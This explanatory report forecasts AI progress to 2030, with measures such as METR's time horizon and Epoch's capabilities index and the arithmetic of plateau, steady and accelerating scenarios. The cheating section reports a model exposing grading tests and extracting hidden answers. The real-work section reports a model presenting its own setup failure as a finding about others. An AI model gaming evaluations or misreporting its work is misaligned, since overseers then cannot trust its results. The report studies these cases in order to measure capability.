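# Forecasting general-purpose AI to 2030: plateau, steady growth or acceleration

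## The question, the three trajectories and the basic terms

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and research. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, such models could not reliably write working software or pass professional exams in law and medicine. Three years later they could do both. Whether progress will continue at that pace until 2030 is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a review of the evidence that a group of governments initiated and more than 100 experts wrote. It concludes that progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically, and it reports little agreement among specialists about which is most likely.

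### How developers make and run a model

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and have it predict what comes next. After each error, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. Pretraining a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Analysts measure training compute, the total number of calculations used, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 1e26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

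A pretrained model is good at continuing a text but much worse at working through a problem. Since 2024 developers have relied on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to improve its problem-solving. They collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts them, and the training program reinforces whatever reasoning led to correct answers. This suits mathematics and coding far better than teaching a class or designing a building, where success is hard to check. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), notes that the gains also seem to carry over to other kinds of work less readily than those from pretraining. Much of the dispute about the next four years is over how far the gains from reinforcement learning carry over.

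Inference means running the finished model. It also uses computing power, and since 2024 developers have found that using more of it produces better answers, because the model can write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line and chose the coffee bean. So a model's ability is no longer fixed when its training ends, but depends partly on how much inference compute a user is willing to pay for.

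### What drives progress

Compute is the driver with the clearest record. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year up to 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*; Hobbs and colleagues say it more than quadrupled each year from 2010. Developers were willing to pay for this because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its compute, data and size. Scaling laws describe past results and may not hold for larger models, and a lower prediction error does not necessarily make a model more useful.

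Algorithmic progress means better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The underlying study could not rule out any factor from two to six a year. Gains from compute and methods multiply, so a developer with five times the compute and methods 2.8 times as efficient can do what would have taken 14 times the compute a year earlier.

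Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. All of this takes money. A frontier training run cost around $500 million in computing by the end of 2025, and estimates for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. Progress has depended on all of these inputs at once, so the first to run short limits its pace. Forecasters call that input the binding constraint, and much of their work is finding out which input will run short first, and when.

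### Where frontier AI stands in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the slightly older model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, counts three jumps in the ability of coding agents since November 2025. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Models do less well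 on work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none of them, including the two ECI leaders, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

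### The trajectories as growth rates

"Plateau", "steady growth" and "acceleration" describe how fast capability grows, whatever level it has reached. The simplest way to express this rate is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double.

On a plateau, frontier capabilities stop rising, or nearly so. Under steady growth, the doubling time stays constant, so growth is exponential rather than a fixed amount each year. Under acceleration, each doubling takes less time than the last. Slowing falls between a plateau and steady growth, with capabilities still rising but each doubling taking longer than the last.

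Suppose a measure of capability stands at 1 at the end of 2026 and has been doubling every six months (a round number, chosen for easy arithmetic). The changes of pace in this table come from Hobbs and colleagues' extrapolations.

| Trajectory | Rule | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | One more doubling, then none | 2 | 2 |
| Slowing | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 3.4 | 25 |
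| Steady growth | Every doubling takes six months | 4 | 256 |
| Acceleration | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 4.4 | about 40,000 |

After one year, the lower three rows are so close together that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, but after four years they are far apart. Forecasters therefore cannot expect data from 2027 to do much to distinguish the trajectories, except perhaps to rule out an early and complete stop.

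The bottom row is also extremely sensitive to its assumption. If each doubling took 3% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the figure for 2030 would be about 500, only twice that for steady growth. And the 10% rule cannot hold for long. The doubling times run 6 months, 5.4, 4.86 and so on, and their running total approaches 60 months without ever reaching it. The rule therefore implies an unlimited number of doublings in the five years to the end of 2031, and so infinite capability by that date. Acceleration in this sense can only describe a limited stretch of years.

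Analysts divide the range differently. Hobbs and colleagues use four classes, separating stalling from slowing. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, uses three: progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Its lowest class is a slowdown, and it has no separate class for a true plateau, so the lowest classes in the two schemes do not mean the same thing.

### Forecast, projection and scenario

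People use these three words loosely, and a good many quarrels about AI timelines come from treating one as another.

A forecast attaches a probability to an event. In a study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath. Because this forecast has a number and a date, later events can count for or against it. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a much harder tier about four years before that date. This suggests that the experts expected slower progress than they got, although one early success does not refute a 50% forecast.

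A projection extends a trend under stated assumptions. For example, if the length of the software tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability keeps doubling every seven months, models will handle tasks lasting several days by 2030. A reader can accept this projection without believing that the doubling will continue. It becomes a forecast only when someone says how likely that is.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to theirs, and GO-Science leaves likelihoods out of scope because it uses scenarios to test whether a policy would still work in very different conditions. A list of four scenarios therefore does not imply that each has a 25% chance, and including a plateau means only that the evidence could not rule it out.

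### From a vague question to one with an answer

The question "Will AI plateau by 2030?" lacks a measure, a threshold and an exact date, so two people could agree on every fact about 2030 and still answer it differently.

The three trajectories describe what the best models can do, so they have to be measured by capability. Figures for economic growth, employment or company revenue cannot show which trajectory AI is following. Economic effect needs a separate forecast because it also depends on adoption, and the pace of adoption varies. Programmers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Capability could stop rising in 2028 while its economic effect kept growing for a decade, as firms learned to use the models they had. Models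 could also improve fast while output per worker hardly changed. GO-Science also separates how widely people use AI from its effect on jobs.

The choice matters even among measures of capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the ECI by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Whether AI appears to be accelerating also depends on the measure, even within one research group's findings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that the same speedup may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

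The time horizon is one example. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes METR's version as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Setting a threshold on it requires choosing a recent growth rate as the baseline, and the published figures disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a doubling time of about seven months, and Newsroom America gives four. GO-Science reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or a doubling roughly every three months. Over the four years to the end of 2030, "steady growth" would then mean a 116-fold increase at the slowest of these rates and a 65,000-fold increase at the fastest. A four-month doubling time would be acceleration relative to the seven-month figure but a slowdown relative to the three-month one.

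The question might then be whether the longest 50% time horizon that METR reports for any publicly released model will grow by less than a factor of two between 31 December 2028 and 31 December 2030. Steady doubling every seven months would give a factor of about 11 over those two years, and doubling every three months would give 256. Growth of less than a factor of two would therefore be a plateau by either baseline. On the same measure, a factor of 2 to 11 counts as slowing, 11 to 256 as steady growth, and anything above that as acceleration. The band for steady growth is wide because the published rates differ so much.

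Forecasts on yes-or-no questions are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the plateau a 10% probability scores 0.01 if it does not happen and 0.81 if it does.

The wording still needs a rule for what happens if the measure stops being useful before the date. Hobbs and colleagues stop their extrapolations at tasks of one month because they assume the time horizon is no longer a useful indicator beyond that length. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If the best models can finish nearly every task in the test, the reported time horizon may flatten while the models go on improving, and without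 a rule for this case the result would be recorded as a plateau. The person who writes the question should name a second measure in advance and say what would trigger the switch.

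## Choosing a measure of progress

A forecast to 2030 needs a measure with room for four more years of improvement. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, lack that room. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on FrontierMath, and OpenAI also reported that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

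### What goes wrong with a single benchmark

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the top. Suppose a model scores 50% and its capability then rises by one unit every six months. On a standard logistic curve, the next four scores are 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 although progress has not slowed, and someone watching only this benchmark would report a plateau. Near the bottom of the curve, steady progress looks like acceleration. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark is most sensitive to differences in capability close to its own level of difficulty.

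*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks often contain only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the test. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks with checkable answers, so scores tend to rise fastest on those tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

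### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids the percentage scale by expressing difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
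3. It connects the model to a set of tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. Fitting it gives h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

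Take an invented model with h = 4 hours and β = 1:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its four-hour 50% horizon, or one hour. With a shallower curve, say β = 0.6, the 50% horizon would stay at four hours but the 80% horizon would drop to about 24 minutes. Real curves can be even shallower. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

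The time horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and perhaps much less for someone who knows the code. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

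### The values, and how far to trust them

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The first five rows below come from that release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
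|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The first five rows predate the correction, so the real jump to Opus 4.6 was probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

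The change of suite also shortened the measured doubling time for models since 2023, from 165 days to 131. On the new suite, the doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024, but it stayed at about 196 days over the whole period from 2019. The choice of starting year therefore explains much of the gap between the "seven months" and "three months" that different authors quote.

The intervals in the table widen because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so a strong model fails too few of them to show where its limit lies. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had to estimate the times for the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

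Near that ceiling, an analyst's reasonable choices can change the estimate considerably. In a review of its own method, METR recalculated the Opus 4.6 horizon using only the tasks it had kept private, and the figure fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also replaced the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This improved the model's record but cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Even so, METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

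Estimates of the growth rate are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate, but one that grows with task length would. For instance, the true doubling time could differ if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

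The method also assumes that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian dropped this assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast doublings between 2 and 30 minutes could have come from the tasks rather than from faster underlying progress.

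### When models cheat

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same tools. Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in one task extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

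METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

How cheating is scored could easily change whether a forecast looks too high or too low. In January, Cotra's median prediction for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Sol's result falls below that range if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. By March, Cotra already thought the prediction was much too low, though without taking the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

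METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is meant to increase the maximum task length that the suite can measure. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is longer than any task in the January suite, so the new figure depends on the new tasks and on how well METR has estimated their length. It should not be plotted on the same trend line as the older values without a check on models that attempted both suites.

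### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has found similar exponential trends in time horizons outside software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A model might handle a day's work in one occupation but only a few minutes' work in another. The agents METR tested also did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

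*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The title overstates the case, because those horizons are extrapolations rather than METR measurements, and the gap is within the range METR expects between kinds of work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This matters more for forecasting, because if the slower growth continued, the growth rate for software tasks would be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish whether it is.

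### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the ECI, to avoid saturation. Harder tests can still distinguish between models that score near the maximum on easier ones. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

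Nobody can observe C or D directly, so Epoch AI estimates them all together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores in its database. Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks. If a model scores 90% on one and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and the sizes of the two scores help to show by how much. A third benchmark that shares some models with the second can then be linked to the first as well. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes that the fit uses no information about dates or compute. Any trend over time therefore comes from the scores.

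The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 174 is not "16% better" than 150.

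Two small models from August 2025 illustrate how much difference a point makes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano, at about 139 points, solved 8% of a FrontierMath problem set, and GPT-5 mini, at about 142, solved 19%. Benchmark results scatter around the fitted curve, but if these two lay exactly on it, each point would raise the odds of solving a problem by about 37%, and 14 points would take a model from 8% to nearly 90%.

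Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about fourteen points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a benchmark with a slope like this one's could go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about a year.

The ECI formula has the same form as METR's, but uses capability where METR's uses the logarithm of the time horizon. Steady growth therefore means a constant number of points a year on the ECI, which plots as a straight line, and a constant doubling time for the time horizon. If progress accelerated, the ECI line would bend upwards.

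The top scores changed quickly in late 2026. In Lee's comparison of the leading models, GPT-6 Astra was first with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported a score of 166 for Fable 5.1, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra, and the five-point rise equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

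Some of this movement comes from changes in the scores of existing models. Between two Epoch AI publications, Fable 5.1 gained two points and GPT-6 Astra gained three, probably because Epoch AI refits the index as results come in. These changes equal about two months of progress at the trend rate, so a forecaster should compare only scores from the same edition of the index.

The ECI can also help detect a change of pace. METR used it in a study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study found progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

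But the index is biased towards work that a program can grade, because the tests it combines are. Averaging also hides unevenness. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and postgraduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test. A score of 174 also doesn't show what the model could do in an office.

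### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tried to answer that last question using its own workplace. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Hong and colleagues graded the output against the standards they apply to staff. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

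Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. They may have earned the easier marks, so this does not mean they are 65% of the way to automating the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

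In the further test in November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on the ECI. So models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in useful work, although the sample was small. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of the employee standard. In research work, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to have models grade the work.

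METR's November update found a similar weakness. Models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

Tests like these are slow and expensive, and Epoch AI's covers the work of a single research group and has not run long enough to show a trend. The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This was sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but if the testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay at 65% for years while models take over more of the work. Forecasters using this measure should fix the list of tasks at the start, or count how many AI has taken over.

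### Which measure for which forecast

The ECI is the best of these measures for judging whether frontier progress will slow, hold steady or speed up by 2030. It can keep tracking progress as long as people write harder benchmarks, and a change of pace shows up as a bend in its trend line. Its drawback is that its units mean little to anyone outside the field.

The time horizon is better for explaining a forecast, since most people can picture a task that takes a day or a week, and its record goes back to 2019. A forecasting question that uses it should specify the version of the task suite and how cheating is counted. It should also switch to the ECI once the best models pass the longest time horizon METR considers reliable, which was 16 hours on the January suite.

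Forecasts about jobs or the automation of research need tests on real work, even though the evidence is thin. The question "Will a model meet Epoch AI's employee standard on at least half of its October 2026 tasks by the end of 2028?" is narrow, but it is much closer to what an employer wants to know than a forecast in ECI points. All three measures cover only work done at a computer, so a scenario that includes robots or care work needs a broader measure, such as the OECD's capability indicators.

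## Extending the trend to 2030

Extending a trend requires a starting value, a growth rate and a rule for how the rate changes. In an annex to their February 2026 OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues chose all three for METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that a model completes about half the time. They start at 137 minutes, METR's original estimate for GPT-5, and use a growth rate of one doubling every seven months.

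Four curves extend the trend to 2030. In the first, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In the third, every doubling takes seven months. In the fourth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

### The arithmetic

Let d be the length of the first doubling and r the factor by which each doubling's length differs from the last, so r is 1.3, 1 or 0.9 for the three curves that keep rising. The doublings take d, dr, dr² and so on. The time T for n of them is

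T = d + dr + dr² + … + dr^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by r shifts every term one place along. Subtracting the original line then cancels everything except the two ends, leaving rT − T = dr^n − d, and so

T = d(r^n − 1)/(r − 1)

When r is exactly 1 this divides by zero, but then the sum is just n × d. A forecaster usually knows the time and wants the number of doublings, which is

n = ln(1 + T(r − 1)/d) / ln r

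The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025. The 56 months from the end of that month to the end of June 2030 allow eight doublings at a constant seven months each. On the slowing curve, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 30% longer than the one before, which gives ln(1 + 56 × 0.3/7) / ln 1.3 ≈ 4.66 doublings. On the accelerating curve, the first also takes seven months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, which gives ln(1 − 56 × 0.1/7) / ln 0.9 ≈ 15.3.

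| Curve | r | Doublings by mid-2030 | Time horizon | Figure in the OECD paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | – | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | 1.3 | 4.66 | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | 1 | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 0.9 | 15.3 | about 90,600 hours | over 1 month |

The results match, since Hobbs and colleagues appear to round down. Their rule implies 90,600 hours, but they don't extrapolate past one month and so don't endorse that figure.

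At one point the annex gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes instead of 137, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes. Using the higher figure would raise the starting point by 58%, or two-thirds of a doubling, and bring every date on the constant curve forward by less than five months. An error in the doubling time would matter much more, because its effect grows with every doubling.

Hobbs and colleagues ran the same exercise on six other kinds of task and found doubling times ranging from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for driving a car without human intervention. If these trends continue for 56 months, there would be 22 doublings for science questions and fewer than three for driving, so the forecast depends heavily on the kind of task.

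### How far the fast scenario moves

Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% figure in the accelerating curve is relatively arbitrary. They also estimate when other values would lead to the fast scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of task. Their dates fit a target of about 20 doublings from the starting point.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Date in the OECD paper | 20 doublings complete | Formula reaches infinity |
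|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2037 | mid-2037 | never |
| 3% | 2034 | 2034 | 2045 |
| 10% | 2030 | end of 2030 | August 2031 |
| 30% | 2027 | autumn 2027 | autumn 2027 |

A parameter that nobody has measured well moves the scenario by ten years. The difference between 3% and 10% accounts for about four of those years and would be very hard to detect in a few noisy data points.

The last column comes from the formula. When r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so T approaches d/(1 − r). If d is seven months and r is 0.9, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within 70 months.

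AI progress cannot follow the accelerating curve indefinitely, and the length of the individual doublings gives a rough idea of where to stop using it. The 20th doubling takes about a month and the 50th little more than a day. Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months, so well before the 50th doubling the formula requires capability to double many times within a single training run. A forecaster can use the curve only while its doublings are long compared with the time it takes to build and train a model.

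### Calendar months and working months

The OECD's "24 days" has a units problem. Hobbs and colleagues cut off their curves at 43,830 minutes, a calendar month including nights and weekends, but METR measures horizons in working time. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour that a model can replace half the time. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month, while a calendar month has about 730 hours.

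Converted to working time, the slowing curve's "2 days" is about seven working days, the constant curve's "24 days" is three and a half working months, and the cut-off is about 4.4 working months. According to the paper's summary, AI in the constant scenario can do many professional tasks that take people a month. Most readers will picture a month at the office, but by the paper's own numbers the tasks would be more than three times as long.

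On the constant curve, the horizon reaches a working month in June 2029 and a calendar month in September 2030. On the slowing curve, it reaches them in 2033 and 2041, because doublings have become very slow by then.

### The curves against the 2026 measurements

The stalling curve levels off at 274 minutes. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, then at 320 on the larger task suite of January 2026. Both estimates are above the stall level, but the interval for the second starts at 170 minutes, so they did not settle whether the model had passed it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the OECD paper, and the interval Cotra gives for it starts at 5.3 hours (318 minutes), which is above the stall level.

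The larger suite also raised GPT-5's estimate, from 138 minutes to 214. Doubling the new figure gives a stall level of 428 minutes, or 7.1 hours. Opus 4.6's main estimate exceeds that level, but the lower end of its interval does not, and METR's recalculation from private tasks alone (7 hours 11 minutes) exceeds it by only three minutes. Models still most likely passed the stall level around the time of publication. A plateau before 2030 remains possible, but it would have to start from a higher level than the one in the paper.

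The rising curves were also too low. Starting from 137 minutes, the constant curve reaches 12 hours in March 2027 and the accelerating one in February 2027. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, a year ahead of the faster curve. Part of that lead comes from the change of tasks, but even starting from the revised 214 minutes, the constant curve would not have reached 12 hours until November 2026, nine months after Opus 4.6 did.

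### The projection again, from February 2026

A new projection can start from a time horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026. Choosing the growth rate is harder because METR published three for its current suite, each fitted to a different period. Going from 12 hours to a working month takes 3.8 doublings.

| Models included in METR's fit | Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | End of 2030 |
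|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | 3.4 working years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | 78 working years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | about 6,800 working years |

The projected dates for reaching tasks that take a working month are fairly close together, but by the end of 2030 the slowest and fastest rows differ by a factor of 2,000. Task lengths that far out mean little, because nobody can time a person on a 78-year task and work on that scale depends on organising people and dividing up jobs. The OECD's decision to stop at a month therefore looks wise, although the month it used was too long.

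The starting value is also uncertain. If horizons double every 131 days, the interval for Opus 4.6 puts a horizon of one working month between July 2026 and November 2027. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the dates forward by only seven to ten weeks at the same rate.

According to Faisal, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues reports that the best models complete tasks of about 40 hours, or a working week. This figure, which depends on METR's new tasks, provides a rough check on the trend. It falls between the 33 hours projected for that date at the 196-day rate and the 56 hours projected at the 131-day rate.

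These horizons are all for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most employers. At 80% reliability, Opus 4.6's horizon was just over one hour. If that grows at the same rates, it will reach a working month in the second half of 2028 with a doubling time of 131 days, or around the start of 2030 with one of 196 days. METR reports very similar trends at the two reliability levels, which supports using the same rates. But the 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon for GPT-5, and about eleven times for Opus 4.6. If the gap keeps widening, reliable month-long work will come later than these dates.

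Work inside companies may lag further. Naam found a 33-fold to 41-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and companies' internal work, which is about five doublings. If that gap stayed constant, horizons in real work would trail the benchmark by a little under two years at 131 days per doubling, or nearly three years at 196. If they also grow more slowly, the delay would lengthen over time.

### Whether the faster pace will last

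The three doubling times in the table come from one dataset, and fits that start later show faster growth. One explanation is that progress sped up around 2024 and will stay fast. Another is that reinforcement learning gave developers a large one-time gain.

The argument for a one-off gain is that reasoning training could expand much faster than training as a whole only because it started with little of developers' computing power. Hobbs and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed a tenfold increase in this compute between two models released four months apart. They put the general growth rate at about tenfold a year, against fourfold for total training compute. If reasoning training started at a tenth of the total and both kept growing at those rates, it would take up a quarter after one year and over 60% after two. Soon after that, it could grow only as fast as the total. They cite one estimate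 that growth will slow to that rate in 2026.

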